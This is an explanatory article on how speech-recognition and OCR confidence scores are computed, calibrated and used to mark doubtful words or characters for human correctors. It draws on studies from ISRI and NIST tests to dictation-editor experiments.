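# Confidence shading in speech-recognition and OCR transcript correction

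## How recognisers score words and how editors mark the doubtful ones

Confidence shading means marking words in a machine-made transcript according to how likely each one is to be right. The transcript comes from a recogniser, a program that turns speech into text (automatic speech recognition, ASR) or images of pages into text (optical character recognition, OCR). The recogniser gives each word or character a confidence score, usually from 0 to 1, that estimates the chance it is correct. An editing program can use these scores to colour, underline or fade the doubtful places, so that the corrector knows where to look first. OCR editors also flag single doubtful characters as "suspect".

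Post-editing means correcting a recogniser's text instead of typing it from scratch, and hospitals have long relied on it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) followed 217 dictated notes from two health care organisations. The error rate was 7.4% in the recogniser's output, 0.4% after a professional transcriptionist edited it, and 0.3% in the version physicians signed. Almost all of the improvement came from the transcriptionist's editing, which confidence shading should make faster or more thorough.

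### Three kinds of error

A recogniser can go wrong on a word in three ways. A substitution error puts another word in place of the one spoken, an insertion error adds a word that nobody spoke, and a deletion error leaves a spoken word out. Suppose a witness says "she did not see the second car turn" and the recogniser returns "she did see the second card to turn":

| Spoken | she | did | not | see | the | second | car | – | turn |
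|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she | did | – | see | the | second | card | to | turn |
| Error | | | deletion | | | | substitution | insertion | |

The word error rate (WER) adds up the three kinds and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words spoken = (1 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 37.5%

Insertions add to the numerator of the WER but not the denominator, so a very bad transcript can score above 100%. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists rough rates for the best systems of 2023–4: 1.4% for cleanly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers, 11% for meetings, and 25.5% for dinner parties with distant microphones. The corrector's work can therefore range from fixing occasional errors to nearly retyping the transcript.

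WER gives every word the same weight. In the example, writing "card" for "car" and dropping "not" each count as one error, although most readers would correct the first on sight and the second reverses the testimony. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like to give important words more weight but have not found a measure that suits every use.

The patent *Speech recognition confidence level display*, filed in December 1997, gives the example of a medical report in which "there are no signs of cancer" loses one word and becomes "there are signs of cancer". The result is grammatical and plausible, and a quick reader can easily miss the change. A spelling checker would also pass the sentence, since every word is spelled correctly. The patent's main reason for marking doubtful words is that spelling checkers miss such errors.

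Research on ordinary proofreading supports the point. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) gave 48 people four printed passages of about 350 words, each with 24 planted errors. In passages without marks, they corrected 76% of the misspellings but only 39% of the errors of meaning, such as "moon" for "sun", which are the closest to what a recogniser produces. In the other passages, bold italic type marked the errors. Accuracy over all kinds of error rose from 59% to 83%, and accuracy on errors of meaning rose by 37 percentage points. Readers gave a wrong correction for only 7% of the marked errors, but they overlooked nearly four in ten of the unmarked ones.

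These promising figures come from a test in which Shafto had planted the errors and so could mark every one. An editing program can use only confidence scores, so the benefit of marking depends on how well those scores separate wrong words from right ones.

### Scores from a word confusion network

Older recognisers used two separate statistical models, one of how words sound and one of which words tend to follow each other. For each utterance they could produce a lattice, a web of overlapping word guesses in which every path from start to end is a possible sentence with its own probability. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000) showed in *Finding consensus in speech recognition* how to turn a lattice into a simpler structure, the word confusion network.

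Their algorithm first merges guesses of the same word that overlap in time, adding up the probabilities of the paths that run through them. It then groups guesses of different words for the same stretch of sound, until every guess has a place in a single row of positions. Some paths have no word at a given position, and their probability goes to a "delete" option, the hypothesis that the speaker said nothing there. With that option included, the probabilities at each position sum to 1. The recogniser outputs the most probable option at each position.

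Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, illustrate this with a network of four positions whose best result is "the cat sat". With invented numbers, such a network might look like this:

| Position | Competing options | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 0.92, a 0.05, delete 0.03 | the |
| 2 | cat 0.55, cap 0.30, hat 0.15 | cat |
| 3 | delete 0.60, has 0.40 | (nothing) |
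| 4 | sat 0.85, sad 0.10, delete 0.05 | sat |

The probability of the winning option serves as its confidence score. "The" is fairly safe here and "cat" is doubtful. The output shows nothing at position 3, but the network assigns a 40% probability to "has" there. An editor with access to the network can mark that gap as a possible deletion error.

The scores helped predict whether a word was right. On recorded telephone conversations, Mangu and colleagues found that a word with no competitor at its position was right 97% of the time, and the higher-scoring of two competitors was right 90% of the time. Those two cases made up half of all positions. However, the probabilities tended to be too high, because the lattice holds only some of the sentences the speaker might have said, and the rest get no probability. A common remedy was to train a second, smaller model to convert the raw probabilities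 into more accurate ones.

### Scores from end-to-end recognisers

Most current recognisers, such as OpenAI's widely used Whisper, are end-to-end, meaning that one neural network turns sound into text. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) explains that such models do not produce lattices, so the older ways of computing confidence do not apply to them. The score comes from the network's last step instead.

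The network writes its text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step it assigns a raw number *s* to every token in its vocabulary, which for Whisper means 51,865 numbers. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to 1:

confidence of token *y* = exp(*s*<sub>y</sub>) / Σ<sub>v</sub> exp(*s*<sub>v</sub>), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary

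A word of several tokens needs a single score, which can be the mean or the minimum of the token scores. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, take the mean. The choice can change which words an editor shades. If a word has two tokens with scores of 0.98 and 0.52, the mean is 0.75 and the minimum is 0.52, so an editor that marks everything below 0.7 would mark the word only if it used the minimum.

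Softmax scores are often too high. A recogniser is well calibrated if about 80% of the words it scores at 0.8 are right, and overconfident if fewer are. Huo and colleagues tested Whisper on recorded sentences mixed with speech-like noise at 29 levels. It was reasonably well calibrated on clean and moderately noisy speech. When the noise was much louder than the voice, calibration broke down, and between 10% and 20% of all tokens were wrong but scored above 0.7. This is a serious problem for correctors because high-scoring errors are most common in the recordings that have the most errors overall.

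Other scores are too low, so correct words get marked as doubtful. A recogniser usually tracks several candidate sentences and chooses the one with the best total score, which may include a token that was the second or third choice at its step. Jia and Van hamme point out that the softmax score of a second-choice token cannot exceed 0.5, and that of a third-choice token cannot exceed one third, even if the token is correct.

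Better calibration does not necessarily give better shading. Huo and colleagues built a correction that lowers suspiciously high scores, and in heavy noise it cut the average gap between score and accuracy by 58%. But it barely improved the separation of wrong tokens from right ones. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of right tokens rejected, fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. Even in light noise it was about 25%. In a text with 5 wrong tokens in every 100, a threshold with a 25% equal error rate would mark about 4 of the wrong tokens along with about 24 correct ones. If an editor can set its threshold anywhere, it needs scores that rank errors below correct words, and it matters much less whether 0.8 means 80%.

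The move to end-to-end recognisers also made deleted words harder to flag, because a softmax score belongs to a token in the output and a deleted word has no token. Jia and Van hamme leave deletion errors out of their evaluation for this reason. Researchers have built add-on models that try to predict deletions, but with ordinary word scores alone, an editor has nothing to mark when the recogniser drops "no" from "no signs of cancer".

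### From score to mark

An editor marks each word that scores below a set threshold. In an invented transcript of 100 words, 8 are wrong. With the threshold at 0.7, the editor marks 10 words, of which 5 are errors and 5 are false alarms, meaning correct words that were marked. Precision, the share of marked words that are errors, is 5/10, or 50%. Recall, the share of errors that are marked, is 5/8, or 62.5%. The other 3 errors are among the 90 unmarked words, so a corrector who checked only the marked words would miss them.

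Moving the threshold trades one measure against the other:

| Threshold | Words marked | Marked errors | False alarms | Unmarked errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.95 | 25 | 7 | 18 | 1 | 28% | 87.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 catches two more errors but adds 13 false alarms. When only visible words can be marked, deletion errors limit recall at any threshold. If the output also omits two words that the speaker said, there are 10 errors in all, and recall cannot exceed 80% even if the editor marks the entire text.

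In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) found precision and recall of roughly one half in nine current recognisers, which is close to the middle row. The threshold that best balanced the two ranged from 0.55 for one company's recogniser to 0.94 for another's, so a score of 0.9 does not mean the same thing in every program. Most scores are close to 1, so a small change in a high threshold can greatly change the number of words marked. On three German transcripts from Whisper, thresholds between 0.70 and 0.88 marked about 4% of the words, and 0.99 marked 13–21%.

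### Styles of marking, from 1997 to current products

The idea of showing doubt on screen slightly predates the 1997 patent. *Speech recognition confidence level display* cites a 1993 book chapter by Rhyne and Wolf, who suggested that an interface might highlight a result when the recogniser's alternatives were close together. The patent added several levels of marking. A spelling checker needs only two states, since a word is either in the dictionary or not, but a recogniser's doubt varies by degree. The inventors therefore proposed a range of colours, shades of one colour, or changes of type such as bold, italics, size, underlining and blinking. They also let the user choose the number of levels and the threshold above which text stayed plain. The US patent office granted the patent in December 1999. It describes the benefit as "rapid identification" of errors but reports no trial with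 correctors, so the design still needed testing in the late 1990s.

Later editors have used most of these styles. Vertanen and Kristensson underlined words in a shade computed directly from the confidence score *c*, from full red at 0 to white at 1. The line was almost invisible above 0.9, so 0.9 acted as a threshold although the program had none. Because their recogniser used a confusion network, they could also show possible deletions, as underlined gaps 1 + 15(1 − *c*) pixels wide. In the "cat sat" example, "cat" would get a clear pink line, "sat" a faint one and "the" an almost invisible one. A 7-pixel gap would mark where "has" may be missing.

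Kuhn and colleagues mark doubtful words with the wavy red underline familiar from spelling checkers, so a word is either marked or not. *ConFides* (Ha, Lim and colleagues, 2024), an editor for intelligence analysts, varies the opacity of the underline and shows the exact score when the pointer rests on a word. Its scores come from Amazon's transcription service, and Amazon does not disclose how it calculates them. Other designs fade the doubtful words. This suits a reader who wants the gist and is happy to skip those parts, but it makes likely errors harder for a corrector to see. An editor can also provide a command that jumps to the next suspect word, with or without a visible mark. This saves the most time, but correctors may miss errors between jumps because they don't have to read that text.

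Current software commonly provides confidence scores or marks doubtful words. Google's speech service returns scores on request. Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels* gives the example of the question "how old is the Brooklyn Bridge", whose transcript has an overall score of 0.98. whisper.cpp, an open-source program for running Whisper, can print words in red, yellow or green for low, medium and high confidence, as described in its *cli : print color scheme info for --print-colors*. Dictation on Apple's computers underlines "ambiguous text" in blue, and clicking the word shows alternatives. Apple's *Dictate messages and documents on Mac* gives the example of "flour" where the speaker meant "flower".

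The transcript editor from Echo360, a maker of lecture-recording software, comes closest to the 1997 design. A slider sets the threshold, and the editor underlines every word that scores below it. The slider starts at the transcript's average score, so even an excellent transcript opens with some words underlined. For a speaker with a strong accent, Echo360 suggests first lowering the slider to find the terms that the recogniser repeatedly gets wrong, fixing those with search and replace, and then raising the slider to go through the rest one by one.

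The company's help page also warns that word confidence is not the same as accuracy, and that the underlines do not replace reading the whole transcript against the audio. However, when a corrector changes one word and moves on, the editor clears the scores for the whole line, treating all of it as checked. A second error in that line then loses its underline, even if the corrector never noticed it.

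## Scanned pages: suspect characters marked for operators

In the 1990s, OCR programs that read whole pages marked individual characters as doubtful. The Information Science Research Institute (ISRI) at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested the leading programs every year from 1992. Among other things, it measured how many errors a corrector could fix by checking only the marked characters.

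Rice, Jenkins and Nartker (1995), in *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy*, describe two kinds of mark. A program prints a reject character, shown as a tilde, where it cannot identify a character at all. It puts a suspect marker, shown as a caret, in front of a character that it has identified with low confidence. Their example has both:

> This sentenc~ conta^lns reject charact~rs an^d suspect markars.

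The two tildes and the "l" in "contains" are marked errors. The "d" in "and" is a false alarm, and the second "a" in "markars" is an unmarked error. Precision is 75% because three of the four marks are on errors, and recall is also 75% because three of the four errors are marked.

A reject character almost always stands for an error, and the corrector has to supply the missing letter. When a suspect character is right, as it may well be, the corrector only has to confirm it.

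### What the marks were worth in the ISRI tests

The 1995 test covered programs from eight organisations and more than 1,500 pages of business letters, scientific documents, magazines and newspapers. ISRI had four typists enter every passage independently, then reconciled their versions to get a reliable correct text. It counted errors as the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn the program's output into the correct text.

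ISRI then plotted how accuracy would rise as an editor checked more marks, starting with the reject characters, followed by the most doubtful suspects. An editor could correct 20–45% of the errors by checking only 0.5% of the characters. Beyond that point the curves flattened, because a growing share of the marks were false alarms.

Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 10,000 characters, or about five pages. The editor checks 50 marked characters and corrects between 20 and 45 errors. That is a lot of corrections for 50 checks, but at least 55 errors remain, and accuracy rises only from 99% to between 99.2% and 99.45%.

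No real editor was involved in these curves. ISRI's software compared the output with the correct text and counted every marked error as corrected and every unmarked error as missed. Real correctors sometimes get a marked error wrong, as they did in Shafto's proofreading experiment. They also read the words around a mark, so someone checking the "d" in "an^d" might notice "markars" two words later. The curves also measure effort in characters checked rather than minutes, although finding the right spot on a page image can take longer than judging the letter.

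A supplement on documents from the US Department of Energy, which Nartker (1995), in *Quarterly Progress Report*, includes as an appendix, gives separate results for five programs. The sample had 785 pages and about 1.46 million characters. The last column divides the errors by the number of pages:

| Program | Errors | Character accuracy | Errors per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expervision RTK | 32,017 | 97.81% | 41 |
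| XIS OCR Engine | 34,644 | 97.63% | 44 |
| Caere OCR | 37,503 | 97.44% | 48 |
| MAXSOFT-OCRON Recore | 56,746 | 96.12% | 72 |
| Recognita OCR | 57,713 | 96.06% | 74 |

Marking 0.5% of the characters on these pages means about nine marks per page. Even if all nine led to corrections, most of the errors would remain in every program's output.

Error counts also differed greatly between good and bad pages. Expervision's program made about 3 errors per page on the cleanest fifth of the sample and about 155 per page on the worst fifth, which accounted for three quarters of all its errors. The worst pages had broken or touching letters, difficult tables, and lines that curved because they were photocopied from a bound book. A corrector can nearly finish a clean page by checking a handful of marks, but may do better to retype one of the worst pages.

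### How the error rate falls as more characters are rejected

Organisations that process forms often reject the program's answer for a doubtful character, rather than just marking it, and have an operator type the character from the image. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used handwritten digits to study this practice in a 1992 test of more than 40 OCR systems. Most systems gave a confidence score for each of the 58,646 digits, so NIST could reject the least certain answers first and see how many errors remained in the rest.

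In *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, Geist and Wilkinson (1992) write *r* for the share of digits rejected and *e*(*r*) for the error rate among the digits still accepted. The two are related by

*e*(*r*) = [*e*(0) − *f*(*r*)] / (1 − *r*)

where *f*(*r*) is the number of errors rejected so far, as a share of all digits. With perfect scores, every rejected digit is an error until none are left. With useless scores, the system rejects digits at random and the error rate stays where it was.

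The real systems fell between these extremes, and nearly all their curves had the same shape. Up to a rejection rate of 15%, this equation fitted them closely:

*e*(*r*) = [(*e*<sub>0</sub> − *e*<sub>min</sub>) exp(−*r*/*r*<sub>0</sub>) + *e*<sub>min</sub>] / (1 − *r*)

Here *e*<sub>0</sub> is the error rate before any rejection, *e*<sub>min</sub> stands for errors that further rejection hardly reaches, and *r*<sub>0</sub> sets how quickly the benefit runs out. For IBM's system the fitted values were 0.0349, 0.0016 and 0.0523. Putting them into the equation gives these results for every 1,000 digits:

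| Digits rejected | Errors left, IBM's system | Errors left, perfect scores | Errors left, random rejection | Chance that the next rejected digit is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 64% |
| 20 | 24 | 15 | 34 | 43% |
| 50 | 14 | 0 | 33 | 24% |
| 100 | 7 | 0 | 31 | 9% |
| 150 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 4% |

The first 50 rejections remove about 20 errors, the next 50 remove 8, and the 50 after that remove 3. By then the operator has typed 150 digits, about 119 of which the recognizer had already read correctly.

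Geist and Wilkinson call this process "inherently inefficient". The chance that the next rejected digit is wrong is roughly proportional to the error rate among the remaining digits, so it falls as errors are removed. With perfect confidence scores, every rejected digit would be wrong until no errors remained.

They also measured how steeply each curve fell at the start, as a share of the steepest possible fall. For 23 of 26 systems, this was between 53% and 74%, although the systems used very different methods and the worst of the 23 made over five times as many errors as the best. NIST later concluded that the curves had a similar shape because most systems were in effect choosing between only two plausible answers when reading a well-separated digit.

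OCRSYS was the exception. It had the lowest error rate before rejection, about 1.6%, but its confidence scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. According to the fitted curves, rejecting 10% of the digits lowered its error rate only to 1.5%, while the error rate of IBM's system fell from 3.5% to 0.7%. IBM's system was therefore the better choice when operators type the doubtful characters.

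However, a steep curve can also be misleading. Another entrant got much better rejection figures by deliberately submitting an illegal character for many of its doubtful digits. Those answers were certain to be wrong, so each rejection counted as a success, but the system had discarded guesses that might have been right. A page reader that prints a tilde instead of its best guess improves the precision of its marks in the same way.

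Some false alarms are unavoidable. If a badly written digit could equally be a 1 or a 7, even an ideal system will guess right half the time, but it should still give that digit a low score. The systems of 1992 were well short of this limit. Geist classified 10,000 of the digits by eye and typed a question mark for any that looked ambiguous. This rejected 1.22% of them, and 0.35% of the rest were misclassified. At the same rejection rate, the best machine's error rate was more than four times as high. This was one person's performance, but it shows that the images held enough information for much better scores.

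### Errors that no operator sees

*Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996) gives a procedure for using the rejection curve to set a threshold. People first key two representative samples of the forms. The organisation trains its recogniser on one sample and uses the other to tabulate error and rejection rates for every possible threshold. It then picks a threshold where both the remaining errors and the cost of keying are acceptable. The samples have to be different because a recogniser does unusually well on the forms used to train it, so a threshold based on those forms would let through more errors than planned.

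Once the system is running, operators key every answer that scores below the threshold, and answers above it go straight into the output. This spares people from checking everything. Wilson and colleagues describe an OCR system that requires such checking as "economically valueless".

This design therefore lets every unmarked error through. If IBM's system had rejected 10% of the digits, about 7 errors per 1,000 would have gone unchecked. Better operators could not have reduced that number, because they would never have seen those digits. A corrector who reads a whole transcript with confidence shading has a chance to notice an unmarked error.

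An organisation may still reasonably accept those errors, because people also make mistakes when they key everything. Wilson and colleagues note that operators tire quickly at full speed. In applications such as payment processing, OCR combined with selective keying had cost less and been more accurate than keying alone.

The trade-off between rejected answers and remaining errors was much worse for whole words. In NIST's second test, in 1994, systems read handwritten answers from 1990 census forms and got between 40% and 80% of the fields wrong. When the best system rejected half of its answers, 6.3% of the rest were still wrong. Operators would have had to type the rejected half and would not have seen the remaining errors.

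### Flagged words at the National Library of Medicine

The US National Library of Medicine used selective checking to build MEDLINE, its database of biomedical journal articles. *A Study of Style Effects on OCR Errors in the MEDLINE Database* (Garrison, Davis and colleagues, 2005) describes a production line that combined five OCR engines, which scored each character from 1 to 9, with 9 meaning full confidence. Software corrected some of the text using dictionaries and lists of known errors. Operators checked any word that still contained a character scoring below 9.

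The operator saw an image of the word and a list of possible readings, and either picked one or typed the word. When the right reading was not among the first two or three, operators usually typed it, which took longer. Garrison and colleagues therefore wanted to improve the order of the list. They searched authors' institutional addresses from more than 25,000 records for links between type styles, such as italics, and particular misreadings.

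Their results also give some idea of how much checking the scores caused. Garrison and colleagues matched the OCR output with the final database text and counted the characters that differed. They counted characters and not flagged words, so the share of flagged words that were already right is unknown. Grouped by score, the figures are:

| Confidence score | Characters | Changed in the final text | Share changed |
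|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 8,105 | 400 | 4.9% |
| 5–7 | 58,340 | 557 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 188,985 | 1,169 | 0.6% |
| 9 | 1,457,471 | 5,892 | 0.4% |

About 15% of the characters scored below 9, but more than 99% of those were the same in the final text. Nearly three quarters of these low-scoring characters had a score of 8, and they differed in the final text hardly more often than characters with full confidence. In one sample record, an Italian hospital's address, all five letters of "Italy" were correct but scored 8, which was enough to flag the word.

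These figures make the scores look worse than they were. The matching software skipped words in which more than a quarter of the letters differed, and those probably included many of the worst misreadings. The changes also included many edits unrelated to OCR. Operators and software altered capitals and punctuation to fit the library's style, and one operator changed "Coloumbia" to "Columbia" even though the journal had printed it that way.

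Many of the 5,892 changes at score 9 were changes of style, and some may have been corrections to a letter in a word that the system had flagged because of another letter. These changes therefore also shouldn't be treated as errors that the scores had missed. A real misreading in a word where every character scored 9 would not normally have reached an operator. Unless the software caught it, it would have stayed in the database, and the comparison would have counted it as correct. Finding such errors would require checking unflagged words against the printed page.

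The ISRI and NIST curves avoid this problem because they compare the output with independently established answers. But all three sets of figures measure only the marks, not how long operators took over a flagged word or how often they looked at a marked error and approved it. Such mistaken approvals could be a serious risk on a production line where nearly everything flagged turns out to be right.

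### Double keying

Double keying finds doubtful places without confidence scores. Two people type the same text independently, a program compares the two versions, and someone settles each difference by checking the original. An error gets through only if both typists make the same mistake in the same place. If each typist gets 1 character in 100 wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will get the same character wrong about once in 10,000 characters, and they will type the same wrong character even less often.

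The comparison also catches omissions. If one typist skips a word, the other version still has it, and the program shows a gap. A confidence score attached to the visible text cannot flag a missing word. The drawback is that people have to type everything twice, and the purpose of OCR is to avoid typing.

The amount of protection depends on how strictly the program compares the versions. The US Census Bureau had two people key a small share of its forms, mainly to separate usable keying from useless. Wilson and colleagues describe the bureau's test as counting the letters with upward strokes, those with downward strokes and the rest in each answer, then comparing the totals, so "farm" and "form" would pass as identical. ISRI needed a correct text for scoring OCR programs, so it compared its four typists' versions in full.

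ISRI also tried the idea with machines. Its "voting machine" lined up the output of the five programs in the Department of Energy test and, where they disagreed, essentially took the majority's answer. It made 20% fewer errors than Expervision's program, the best of the five. It cut errors by 88% (from 479 to 57) on the cleanest fifth of the pages, but by only 6% (from 24,287 to 22,732) on the worst fifth, where most of the errors were. The programs all worked from the same scanned images, so if one misread a broken letter, others were likely to misread it too.

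## Early dictation editors: highlighted errors and jumping to the next one

The OCR tests did not time anyone correcting text. Dictation researchers began to do so around 2000, because correction was using up the time that dictation saved. *Hands-free, speech-based navigation during dictation*, by Sears, Feng and colleagues, cites a study in which users spent 66% of their time correcting and 33% dictating. Highlighting likely errors, as *Speech recognition confidence level display* had proposed in 1997, seemed an obvious way to reduce correction time. Some researchers also added a command that jumps to the next highlighted word.

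### Correcting by speech and pen

*Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces* (Suhm and Myers, 2001) tested highlighting with 15 students and administrative staff, most of whom had never used speech recognition. After a tutorial and practice session of 45 to 60 minutes, participants read newspaper sentences aloud, about 19 words at a time. The recogniser's transcript then appeared on a touch screen, and participants had to correct all the errors as quickly as possible by tapping each wrong word and replacing it.

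Each participant worked under four conditions, in an order that varied from person to person. In one, participants made corrections with keyboard and mouse. In another, they had to repeat the words that the recognizer got wrong. A third let them respeak a word, spell it aloud or write it by hand, and use pen gestures to delete and select text. The fourth offered the same methods and also highlighted words with low confidence scores. In all four, participants could also choose from a list of alternative words.

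Suhm and Myers measured speed in corrected words per minute, including the time for repeated attempts. Dividing 60 by the speed gives the approximate number of seconds per correction:

| Correction method | Corrected words per minute | Seconds per correction |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and mouse | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Speech and pen | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Speech and pen, likely errors highlighted | 4.1 | 14.6 |
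| Respeaking | 2.7 | 22.2 |

With highlighting, each correction took about 2 seconds longer. In a sentence with five errors, that would add roughly 10 seconds.

However, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two speeds differed by 0.7 words per minute, but Suhm and Myers used a test that allows for comparing several pairs of averages, and it required a difference of at least 1.2 for significance. Applying a margin of 1.2 on either side of the observed difference gives a rough range for the true effect of highlighting, from 1.9 words per minute slower to 0.5 faster. If the speed without highlighting is 4.8 words per minute, highlighting could add about 8 seconds to each correction or save about 1.

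Suhm and Myers nevertheless write that highlighting at this level of accuracy "hurts overall performance". In their abstract they write, more cautiously, that it "may not expedite error correction". The data support the cautious version, since they show no benefit and make a large one unlikely but do not establish harm.

The correction method made much more difference than the highlighting. Each correction took over 3 seconds less with keyboard and mouse than with speech and pen, and respeaking took nearly 10 seconds longer. People spent much of this time on repeated attempts because the recogniser got only 35% of respoken words and 75% of handwritten words right. Highlighting cannot shorten these attempts, so a later experiment with red underlining timed only how long people took to find the errors.

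The trial also does not show whether highlighting helped people find more errors, because Suhm and Myers report how fast participants corrected words but not how many errors they overlooked. Participants had just read each sentence aloud, so they knew what it should say. Someone correcting another person's recording does not have that advantage and might benefit more from the highlighting.

The editor with highlighting also had a "Select Next Error" button, which selected the next stretch of doubtful words. The other three conditions lacked this button, so if the slowdown was real, either the highlighting or the button could have caused it. The button may have taken people to correct words that they then had to inspect, or past errors with high confidence scores that they had to go back for.

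### Why 89% accuracy is less than it sounds

Suhm and Myers blame inaccurate confidence scores for the highlighting's failure to speed up correction. They expected perfect highlighting to help, but their editor correctly classified only 89% of words as right or wrong. It highlighted words that scored below 0.6, the threshold that minimized the total number of unmarked errors and false alarms.

The 89% accuracy should be compared with a baseline of about 75%, the share of dictated words the recogniser got right. An editor that marked nothing would have reached that baseline while missing every error. The true baseline is probably a little higher, because some of the recogniser's mistakes were deletion errors.

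In 100 words with 25 errors, an accuracy of 89% means 11 mistakes by the highlighter. Suhm and Myers do not divide these into unmarked errors and false alarms, and the split makes a great difference to the corrector:

| The 11 mistakes | Marked errors | False alarms | Unmarked errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unmarked errors | 14 | 0 | 11 | 100% | 56% |
| 6 unmarked errors, 5 false alarms | 19 | 5 | 6 | 79% | 76% |
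| All false alarms | 25 | 11 | 0 | 69% | 100% |

In the first case, the corrector can trust every highlight but has to search the unhighlighted text for nearly half of the errors. In the last case, the corrector could safely skip the unhighlighted text but would have no way of knowing that.

These figures are all better than the precision and recall of roughly one half that Kuhn and colleagues found in current recognisers. The 2001 scores were not necessarily better, though, because high precision is easier to reach when a quarter of the words are wrong. If the highlighter in the middle row were used on a text with 5 errors in 100 words, and still marked 76% of the errors and 1 in 15 of the correct words, it would mark about 4 errors and 6 correct words. Its precision would fall from 79% to 38%. Its accuracy would rise to about 92%, which is lower than the 95% it would get by marking nothing.

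When the error rate is high, the problem is too much highlighting. On the middle row's figures, the editor would highlight about a quarter of all words, or nearly five per sentence. Vertanen (2009), in *Efficient Correction Interfaces for Speech Recognition*, suspects that people then ignore the highlighting and check the whole text carefully.

The 0.6 threshold also gives false alarms and unmarked errors equal weight, although they rarely matter equally to a corrector. A false alarm usually takes a moment to check, while an unmarked error may end up in the finished document.

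### Highlighting with and without a jump command

Endo, Ward and Terada, working in Japan, reported a more favourable result in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?* (2002). They proposed an editor that highlights suspect words and has a command for jumping to the next one, and concluded from "simple experiments" that these functions can be valuable, even with the recognisers of the time.

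*認識信頼度を用いた誤認識修正支援エディタの検討* ("A study of an editor that uses recognition confidence to help correct recognition errors"), an earlier technical report by the same three researchers from October 2001, describes such an editor in more detail. It reports that dictating a Japanese text of about 700 characters took about 2 minutes, or around 5 minutes including corrections, while typing it took between 6 and 8 minutes.

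In their first test, five people corrected a text of about 120 words, once with every error highlighted and once with no highlighting. There were no false alarms, no unmarked errors and no jump command. These are the times in seconds:

| Participant | With highlighting | Without highlighting | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 378 | 386 | 8 |
| 2 | 335 | 377 | 42 |
| 3 | 371 | 387 | 16 |
| 4 | 375 | 411 | 36 |
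| 5 | 324 | 262 | −62 |

Four of the five people were faster with highlighting, and Endo and colleagues took this as confirmation that highlighting helps most people. But the fifth was so much slower that the average saving was only 8 seconds, or 2%. Even if highlighting had no effect, at least four out of five people would be faster by chance about one time in five. These results are weak evidence that perfect marks would make correctors much faster.

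The second test used imperfect highlighting. Endo and colleagues planted errors in four passages of about 70 words and highlighted words at random, so some highlights fell on errors and others on correct words. Ten people made 44 corrections in all. They corrected the same passage with no help, with highlighting alone, and with highlighting plus the jump command. They also worked on other passages so that they would not memorise the errors.

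On average, people worked 13% faster with highlighting alone than with no help, but only 10% faster with the jump command added. Endo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to participants not being used to jumping between highlights, and more practice might well have changed the result. They did not test whether either gain was statistically significant, and they note that results varied widely between people.

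This design separates highlighting from the jump command, which Suhm and Myers tested together. The results give no sign that adding the jump command helped beginners. They also suggest that accurate highlighting matters more when people can jump. The correlation between speed gain and highlighting quality was only 0.20 with highlights alone, but 0.49 when people could also jump. The jump command stops at every false alarm, which a reader scanning the text can pass over quickly.

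The random highlights are a weakness of the experiment. Real confidence scores tend to be low for particular kinds of word and in badly recognised passages, so real highlights may cluster. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than those a recogniser makes. The 13% gain is encouraging, but the gain from a working dictation program could be larger or smaller.

### What jumping saves, and what it leaves behind

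Endo and colleagues also calculated how much time their editor should save. From earlier measurements of people using text editors, they estimated that judging whether a word is wrong takes 0.8 seconds, moving the cursor to it takes 1.0 second, and deleting and retyping it takes 4.0 seconds. The jump command cuts the cursor movement time to 0.2 seconds.

Let *m* be the share of all words that are marked errors, *f* the share that are false alarms, and *u* the share that are unmarked errors. In a plain editor, the corrector judges every word and fixes every error. The average time per word of text is

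0.8 + (1.0 + 4.0)(*m* + *u*)

With highlighting and jumping, the model assumes that the corrector looks only at the marked words and leaves every unmarked error in place. Each of those errors carries a penalty of *E* seconds, which is the time the writer would be willing to spend to get rid of it. The average cost per word is then

(0.8 + 0.2)(*m* + *f*) + 4.0*m* + *Eu*

The new editor is worthwhile if the second total is no larger than the first, which simplifies to

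*f* + (*E* − 5)*u* ≤ 0.8

At a threshold of 0.70, the invented 100-word transcript from the first section had 5 marked errors, 5 false alarms and 3 unmarked errors. Correcting it in a plain editor takes 120 seconds, with 80 spent reading and 40 spent fixing errors. With the jump command, the corrector finishes in 30 seconds but leaves the three unmarked errors uncorrected.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on *E*, the time penalty for each error. Endo and colleagues used 3 or 5 seconds for an e-mail and 20 seconds for an academic paper. At 20 seconds per error, the total is 90 seconds for the highlighting editor and 120 for the plain one. The two break even at 30 seconds per error. An error in a medical report should carry a much higher penalty than that, so the formula would favour the plain editor.

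In this example, 72 of the predicted 90 seconds saved come from skipping the unmarked words, 12 from leaving three errors uncorrected, and only 6 from moving the cursor faster. If the corrector had to read everything and fix all 8 errors, the jump command would save about 3 seconds out of 120.

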